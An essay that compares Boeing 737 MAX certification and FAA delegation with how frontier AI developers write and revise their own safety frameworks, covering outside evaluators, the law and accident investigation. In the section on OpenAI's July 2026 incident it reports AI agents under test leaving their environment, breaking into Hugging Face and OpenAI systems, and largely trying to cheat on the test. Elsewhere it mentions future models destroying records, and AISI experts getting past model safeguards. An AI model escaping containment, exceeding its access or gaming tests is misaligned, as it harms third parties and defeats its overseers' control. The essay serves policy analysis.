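The FAA's specialists sometimes found a problem, but their managers sided with Boeing. For example, fragments from a broken engine on the MAX could cut the cable that controls the rudder. The FAA had taken this danger seriously since 1989, when debris from an engine disabled the controls of a DC-10 and 112 people died in the crash landing. In 1997 it warned Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would lead to a new review.

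In 2016 FAA managers proposed a way for Boeing to comply without changing the MAX's design. At least six specialists refused to agree. A panel of FAA engineers and managers concluded in January 2017 that the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety, and a review board supported the panel. A senior manager approved the proposal against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials.

The committee found no persuasive answer to the specialists' objections about the rudder cable, although managers are entitled to overrule their staff, and a specialist may demand a costly change that would prevent very few deaths. The cable had nothing to do with the two crashes, but the decision to overrule the specialists shows that a regulator can give way to a manufacturer even on a question it has not delegated.

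A dispute over Boeing's 787 suggests one reason. Boeing removed copper foil that protected part of the wing from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. The FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One official told the committee's staff that building the wings first was a way of gaming the system, because refusal would then cost Boeing millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, replied that Boeing had taken the financial risk itself and could not deliver aircraft without approval.

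### Did delegation make flying less safe?

Two months before the first MAX crash, the FAA announced that deaths per passenger on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. The FAA relied heavily on delegation throughout those years, so delegation can coexist with very safe flying.

The record is weaker evidence that delegation caused the improvement, or that the 2005 changes were harmless. Pilot training, cockpit warnings and air traffic control also affect the death rate, and most of the aircraft in service had designs that the FAA approved before 2005. The figures also leave out the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in aircraft that the FAA had certified, because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines. In May 2019, after both crashes, the FAA's acting head cited "one fatality in 10 years" to foreign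 regulators.

Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The committee's Democratic staff took this as evidence that the system itself was at fault. That is a fair conclusion about the rules in force in 2017, but it does not mean that the FAA should stop delegating. The agency would need many more engineers to do the work itself, and would probably have to hire a lot of them from Boeing.

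### The 2020 law and Boeing's position today

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act gave the FAA the power to approve the individual representatives and banned companies from interfering with their work. It also protected direct contact between representatives and FAA staff, and required manufacturers to disclose any system that, like MCAS, can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot.

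The law also set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying any airliner that lacks a modern display for diagnosing faults, as the MAX does. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and said it might cancel the MAX 10. Congress removed the deadline that December. In exchange, it required the whole MAX family to have a calculated angle of attack to check against the physical sensors, and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. The calculated angle of attack resembles the airspeed indicator that Boeing's managers had rejected in 2013.

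The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, after new legal requirements considerably prolonged the process, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10's approval triggers the new requirements for the rest of the fleet. Existing aircraft must comply within three years.

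Boeing has also regained a separate power, to issue the airworthiness certificate that the FAA requires for each finished aircraft in addition to approving the design. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took turns issuing them. On 20 July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's full authority because the two groups had produced comparable results over eight months, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). The FAA says it will keep inspecting Boeing's production lines.

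The comparison is reassuring, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching. Government certificates did not guarantee quality either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. FAA inspectors were issuing all the certificates for the MAX when Boeing delivered that aircraft in October 2023, but an inspector who looks at a finished aircraft can't see that bolts are missing behind a cabin wall.

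### AI developers write their own standards

Even when Boeing's own employees judged whether it complied with federal rules, Boeing had not written those rules. An AI developer usually decides which dangers its safety framework covers, how dangerous a model must be to need extra safeguards, which tests to run and whether the results allow a release. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's self-certification of the MAX. They add that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. The FAA also had difficulty keeping up with Boeing's expertise, but it could draw on decades of accident investigations and agreed engineering standards.

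A developer that writes its own standard can also change it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to support the claim that they are.

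There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, while honest users still put up with refusals. But a second weakly protected model could help criminals with steps that the first gets wrong. OpenAI must still protect its model better than its rival does, but the least careful company sets that minimum. The clause would be like letting Boeing relax a safety requirement because Airbus had started selling aircraft that did not meet it. There is no well-known case of OpenAI using the clause.

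Anthropic had made such an exception before OpenAI did. In October 2024 it wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures would depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

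Anthropic made the most important change of 2026 in February, when it dropped its promise to pause, regardless of what others did, if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public risk reports, with outside review of some of them. In April Meta updated its framework when it launched its Muse Spark model, and assessed the model for loss of human control as well as for help with weapons and hacking.

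### Do the revisions follow safety findings or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues proposed a test of the timing and direction of revisions but did not run it. A rough attempt using the best-known recent revisions gives a mixed result.

| Revision | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Looser |
| Google, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation as a danger to test for | Stricter |
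| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops the unconditional promise to pause, adds public risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| Meta, April 2026 | Adds loss of control | Stricter |

The dates are weak evidence that the revisions were responses to rivals, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose that five rivals each launch a major model every ten weeks on average, at random times. A revision on any given day would then have a 39% chance of falling within a week after a rival's launch. If four revisions had nothing to do with competition, there would still be about an even chance that at least two looked like a response to a rival. OpenAI's revision came a day after it launched GPT-4.1 and a day before it launched o3, so its own release schedule may explain the timing better than a rival's.

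Barkett and colleagues expect drift to make provisions for adjusting to competitors more entrenched, and this has happened at Anthropic. In 2024 the company mentioned rivals in a footnote as a possible reason to lower its safeguards. By 2026 it cited their behaviour as part of its case for dropping the promise to pause, though no known experiment in between had shown that the danger was smaller. This is the best evidence in the public frameworks that competition has weakened a safety commitment.

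Dropping the promise does not show that Anthropic has become less careful in every respect. The company may have correctly concluded that pausing would achieve little if others continued. It also put off training its next model in November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise. Without a promise, though, outsiders have no commitment to hold a company to when waiting becomes expensive.

### What outside evaluators can see

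Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. METR, the nonprofit that had little time to test OpenAI's o3, has reviewed several of them. In March 2026 it reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer (METR, 2026). Anthropic let METR read five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

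These reviewers have disagreed with the company. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its size and how it framed its questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the August report's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

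One disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, the company told the public that the speed-up was significant but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a speed-up of more than twofold "seems plausible". Without access to the private version, METR could not have discovered that the public statement was more confident than the evidence supported.

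METR then made its own assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

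METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

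Anthropic's reason serves its commercial interests, but it might also be right about safety, since publishing a faster way to build AI could intensify the race. A government inspector would avoid part of this problem. The FAA can examine Boeing's trade secrets without publishing them and then refuse to approve an aircraft, while METR can only publish an opinion. Anthropic also decides whether to invite METR back, which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms, though METR's criticisms suggest that this has not silenced it. Five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

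The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, is closer to an official inspector. It employs its own specialists and tests many leading models before release. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Developers can use such findings to fix a model before release. But the institute relies on developers for voluntary access, and it cannot block a release.

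### What the law requires

California's SB 53 makes developers' promises partly enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, which should make Barkett and colleagues' test easier to apply.

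But the developer still writes the framework, and the state does not approve the AI model. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. Enforcement may even encourage companies to make vaguer commitments, which are harder to break. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, while the unhurried firm in the earlier testing model loses $10 million for each week of delay.

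The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they choose to promise. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. Developers must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $900 million, as much as the unhurried firm would lose in 90 weeks.

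A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if they cannot find qualified evaluators, or if the new model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process. The second exception is sensible for small updates, but it gives a developer in a hurry a reason to play down its changes.

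New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither state requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, and the EU doesn't either.

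## What happens after the first accident

Because AI developers can release models without a regulator's approval, governments may learn that a model is dangerous only after it has caused harm. Aviation regulators check aircraft beforehand and also have an elaborate system for learning from accidents. The first 737 MAX crash was on 29 October 2018, and that system did not prevent the second, 132 days later, on 10 March 2019.

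### Between the two crashes

Boeing and the FAA quickly understood the basic problem. Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing warned pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the aircraft push its nose down repeatedly, and told them to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA made these instructions mandatory the next day. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft, and later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency.

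Boeing began redesigning the software at once. On 27 November its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the work might take about six weeks. When the second aircraft crashed, Boeing was still working towards a target date of 12 April 2019, according to Insurance Journal. By then it had delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the old software, bringing the fleet to 387.

Boeing also kept defending its training target. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots moving from the older 737 should learn about MCAS at Level A, which requires only reading, and told the FAA that the differences MCAS made did not affect flight safety. The rebates it had promised Southwest still gave it a financial reason to take this position.

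### How the FAA estimated the risk

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the new instructions to pilots. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, so this meant a crash about every two years.

The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* explains how its engineers build such an estimate. In simplified form, they multiply three quantities:

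*expected deaths = number of times the fault occurs × chance that it causes a crash × deaths in each crash*

The number of false MCAS activations depends on how often the fault occurs and how much the fleet will fly. The FAA assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation, so the 15 predicted crashes imply about 1,500 false activations. The death toll works out at about 190 per crash, including a few people on the ground.

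The weakest figure was the assumed rate of one crash per 100 misfires. By then MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights. One had crashed, and the other had landed safely with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. At the assumed rate, the chance of at least one crash in two misfires would be about 2%. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the FAA was studying them only because one had crashed, but they were a reason to doubt the assumption. The slow response in Boeing's simulator test would have been another reason, if the FAA had known about it.

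### Why the FAA let the MAX fly

The FAA concluded from the estimate that the fault should be fixed but that flights could continue. The current draft of its handbook separates the risk over the fleet's remaining life from the risk while the manufacturer prepares a correction, which helps officials judge how urgent the work is. The FAA expected this fault to be corrected by July 2019.

A rough reconstruction shows how small the short-term risk could look. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there would be one crash for every 9,600 years of aircraft service. At that rate, a fleet of 400 would have about a 2.4% chance of a crash in the seven months before July. But if half of all false activations caused a crash, the FAA should have expected 1.2 crashes in those months. The case for letting the MAX fly therefore depended heavily on how well pilots would cope with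 them.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that the agency had decided the changes could wait, because pilots were part of the system. In February 2019, he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Bahrami said he did not know the details of the December estimate, and the committee could not find out which senior officials had seen it.

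The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday. But AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reported that the agency lacked data on how people behave in such emergencies. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that FAA guidance did not explain how to account for uncertainty in these estimates. The National Academies also learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method. Officials could follow the process correctly and still treat a guess about pilots as if it were a measurement.

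The second crash showed how poor the guess was. According to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing document (2019), the Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as the emergency instructions described. They did not complete the checklist and could not save the aircraft.

### The grounding

Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its MAX aircraft on the day of the crash. China became the first country to ground the model, on 11 March, and 51 regulators had acted by the time the FAA did. On 12 March the FAA still said that its data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next day Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage was in the position that allows MCAS to operate. The FAA grounded the MAX that afternoon.

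The FAA said other regulators had given it no data to justify a grounding. Waiting for evidence was not unreasonable in itself, but the FAA, like NASA's managers before Challenger, was asking for proof that the aircraft was unsafe. It already knew that MCAS had contributed to one crash and that the software was unchanged.

The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020 (FAA, 2020). The grounding lasted 20 months, about as long as NASA's pause in crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire. It cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and airlines cancelled about 1,200 orders worth more than $60 billion. Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020, when it had about 400 in storage.

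### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution if the company met certain conditions. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached them by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, according to the Fifth Circuit's appeal ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms.

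The Justice Department and Boeing reached a new agreement on 29 May 2025, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. The department would drop the charge, and Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reported. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal reported.

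Victims' families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), their lawyer complained that the court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. The judges reasoned that Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

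The $1.1 billion from the prosecution is about a twentieth of the direct cost of the crashes and the grounding. In terms of the testing model, an aircraft maker has a lot to lose from an accident mainly because regulators can ground its planes and airlines can cancel their orders.

### How aviation learns

Crash investigators are independent of the regulator that approved the aircraft. In the US, the NTSB is separate from both the FAA and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. American courts cannot use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed it takes part. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators were therefore both able to criticise an American design in their reports.

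Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody, which are far more common than crashes. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, not the FAA, runs the system and removes names before sharing the reports. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty.

The regulator can then ground a whole fleet or require a repair, based on what investigators find. Congress can also change the rules, as it did for aircraft certification in December 2020.

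All this depends on crashes being hard to hide and usually leaving wreckage and flight recorders from which investigators can work out the cause. It also depends on the damage being limited. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and the industry survived it. When regulators grounded the MAX, airlines could use other aircraft.

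Learning from an accident is slower when the cause is hard to identify, as it was for Takata's inflators. The cause of the 737 MAX crashes was not hard to identify, but regulators still grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when AI agents left their test environment. They compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were largely trying to cheat on the test, and no human had directed the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

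OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs, and testing resumed within days. The leaders handling the outage did not understand how significant the other team's observation was. The attack on Hugging Face began less than a week after they opened their investigation. As at Boeing and the FAA, people had noticed parts of the problem, but the response to the first incident was too narrow to prevent the second.

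OpenAI already had software to monitor its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned such run was still on hold, while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI also isolated its test environments better and extended its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*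 (2026).

These changes are substantial, but OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's permission before the MAX could carry passengers again.

There is little public evidence that OpenAI's rivals changed their own practices in response. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that AI executives did press the company to explain what had happened. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay in November.

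Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. This resembles the openness of an air accident inquiry, though neither group has the NTSB's legal power to demand evidence.

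### Altman's proposal and existing law

In September 2026 Sam Altman told a conference that some accidents were unavoidable with a new technology, and cited the FAA and the NTSB as models for learning from them. "We're going to learn as much as we can and react from each one," he said, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He also said companies should be willing to slow down if safety work could not stay ahead of their models' capabilities.

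But investigation is only part of the aviation model. The NTSB mostly investigates aircraft that a regulator approved before they carried passengers, and the regulator can ground them after an accident. If the AI industry copied only the investigations, it would rely much more on accidents to find out what was wrong.

When Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told developers to "go ahead" and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, but it cannot make its rivals report their accidents or open their records to an investigator.

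California and the European Union already require some incident reporting, and New York soon will. California's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's incident is not known to have injured anyone, so California might not require a similar one to be reported unless it involved deception of this kind.

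California will publish only anonymised, combined information from the incident reports it receives, so other developers may learn little about how a particular failure happened. None of these laws creates an equivalent of the NTSB, an independent body whose main job is to establish and publish the causes of accidents. Fortune noted that hacking a company is a serious crime when a person does it, but that legal responsibility is unclear when an AI agent does.

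### Will small accidents teach in time?

People who expect AI companies to learn from small accidents can point to OpenAI, which in the summer of 2026 stopped some of its training, published an account of its mistakes and strengthened its safeguards within about six weeks of discovering the attack. The FAA, by contrast, let the MAX fly for more than four months after a crash killed 189 people.

Barkett and colleagues are less confident. They point out that after past disasters, investigators could work out the cause and institutions survived to make reforms. They argue that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or too obscure to explain. OpenAI's investigators could reconstruct the July attack partly because the agents had left written reasoning and messages. A more capable system might destroy such records or leave none that people could read.

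Barkett and colleagues don't estimate how likely such a failure is, which matters because the risk accumulates over repeated accidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each serious AI accident has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable, and that the industry needs five accidents to correct the underlying problem. The chance that at least one of the five is unrecoverable is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If models become more capable between accidents, so that the risk doubles each time, from 1% at the first accident to 16% at the fifth, the chance rises to 28%. The equivalent chance for aviation is practically zero, because no single crash could end the industry or prevent an investigation.

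Small accidents also have to resemble the large one to help prevent it. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack about containing and monitoring its agents, which should help if a future model tries to escape human control. It learned much less about stopping someone from using a model to build a biological weapon.

Even a relevant warning can fail to persuade people. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic argued that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied. NASA, too, kept flying the shuttle despite years of warnings about its O-rings.

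Barkett and colleagues support accident investigation and no-fault reporting, but they don't think developers should wait for accidents. They want each new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety before it reaches more users, and they want people who are not under pressure to ship a release to have the power to halt it.

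## Does competition make products less safe? The statistical and experimental evidence

Studying only famous, deadly disasters, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, Challenger and the Ford Pinto, can't establish whether pressure makes products less safe. Writers who look back at such disasters nearly always find that someone was rushing, but most firms rush. If nine in ten manufacturers worked under pressure from rivals or deadlines, investigators would find it in about nine in ten disasters even if it had no effect on safety. To learn whether pressure matters, they also need to look at firms that faced the same pressure without a disaster, such as Airbus with the A320neo.

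Researchers can make that comparison in industries with many firms and good records of what went wrong. Much of their evidence comes from airlines and from garages that test cars. It also helps to separate the pressures of having many rivals, being in financial trouble and facing a fixed deadline, which the famous cases mix together.

### What happened when American airlines began to compete

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, restricted price competition between American airlines and the entry of new ones. When Congress removed most of these controls, critics feared that airlines would cut maintenance and training to offset lower fares.

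Flying became safer instead. Barnett and Higgins calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, a result included in Rose's review of the research, *Fear of Flying?* (1991). Safety had been improving for decades, so this fall alone does not show that competition was harmless. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend and found that accident rates after 1978 followed it closely. The rates for 1987–90 were slightly above the trend, which could be chance.

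The causes of accidents also suggest that airlines did not neglect maintenance. If they had, a larger share of their accidents should have begun with equipment failures. Oster and Zorn found the opposite at established airlines, where accidents that began with equipment failures fell by 71% per million departures, compared with 54% for accidents of all kinds. Kennet studied the histories of 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation. The engines were no more likely to shut down, so the airlines could apparently do some maintenance less often and still be safe.

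New airlines may have been more dangerous. Barnett and Higgins put the risk of death at 1 in 870,000 flights on 19 new jet airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal crashes, each on a different airline. Studies that counted all accidents generally found no significant difference between new and old airlines.

Lower fares may have saved lives on the roads by persuading people to fly instead of drive. One estimate was about 1,700 fewer road deaths a year. Rose thought this implausibly high, but even a fifth of it would be more than the number of passengers killed on US airlines in any one of the previous ten years.

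These results come from an industry that was still regulated for safety. Congress had ended controls on fares and routes but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's power over maintenance and training. In the late 1970s the agency also tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate fell by more than half. The record therefore shows that competition can increase without making an industry less safe when an outside body sets and enforces minimum standards, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without such a body.

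### Financial trouble and targets

An airline can have many rivals and still make plenty of money. To isolate the effect of profit, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits of 35 American airlines with their accidents the following year, using data from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical amount of variation, its expected accident rate fell by 7.4%. At early-1980s rates, that was a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

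The effect is modest, and the estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be zero. The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. Profits seemed to matter most for safety at small airlines and had no clear effect at the largest. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

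Madsen found a different pattern in 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, where Madsen did the research, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline's chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% by which it missed or beat its profit goal, so airlines close to their goals were at the greatest risk. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously cut safety spending to reach a target, but a manager just short of one has more reason to put off a repair than a manager with no hope of reaching it.

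In 2017, Caskey and Ozel reported a similar pattern for workplace injuries. Injury rates were higher when companies met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than when they missed them or beat them comfortably.

A target within reach works much like a fixed deadline, though the statistical evidence on deadlines is thinner. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied the legal deadlines for American officials to review new drugs. They found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Officials at the drug regulator disputed the data. If the finding is right, a deadline can weaken an outside check as well as a company's own testing.

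### Garages that compete to pass cars

Car inspections show more clearly what happens as the number of competitors rises, because thousands of garages do the same job. Many governments leave emissions tests to private garages. A driver usually wants the car to pass however much it pollutes, and other people breathe most of the pollution. A garage that fails the car may lose that driver's future repair work.

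In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers calculated that one more rival led a garage to pass about one in 100 cars that should have failed.

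Police forces, universities and other organisations that tested only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby, which suggests that the leniency was not caused by something else about busy neighbourhoods. Leniency was also greatest among new garages, which had few regular customers to rely on.

The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market and sometimes adds one. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. After a competitor arrived, the existing firm's overall pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Its pass rate on the emissions test alone rose from about 90% to 95%, so the share of cars failing that test fell by about half.

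The rise was greatest where one firm had previously had a monopoly, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the tiny effect in New York, where most areas were already competitive. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several inspection firms, they also found almost no effect.

They report that air pollution rose by about 20% in places that gained a competitor. Part of that increase may have another cause, because the government mostly added firms where the number of cars was growing. They found no effect on road accidents, even though garages had also become more lenient about safety faults. Drivers may notice bad brakes and have them repaired for their own safety, but they don't have that reason to repair a dirty exhaust.

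Inspection garages are more like the outside evaluators who test AI models than like AI developers. If developers could choose among competing evaluators, an evaluator known for easy passes would have an advantage. Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning each driver to a garage, and a regulator could likewise assign an evaluator to each developer.

### An experimental AI race

There are too few frontier AI developers for statistics of this kind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han instead had members of the public play a simplified race. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, each paired with a stranger and told to act as a company competing for technological supremacy.

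In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

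These rules make a narrow lead very valuable. The table below gives a player's expected points against a rival who always chooses Safe, in a game of nine rounds, which is the average length.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Even at the highest risk, a player could gain 40 points by taking a single gamble and finishing half a step ahead. An AI company that comes second does not usually lose all its customers, so the game probably exaggerates the reward for getting in front.

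The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe in about 56% of rounds whether their maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Players in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of rounds, so people did respond to the danger.

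The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's next move. If a player had just chosen Safe and the rival had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high as if both had chosen Safe. This fits the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe.

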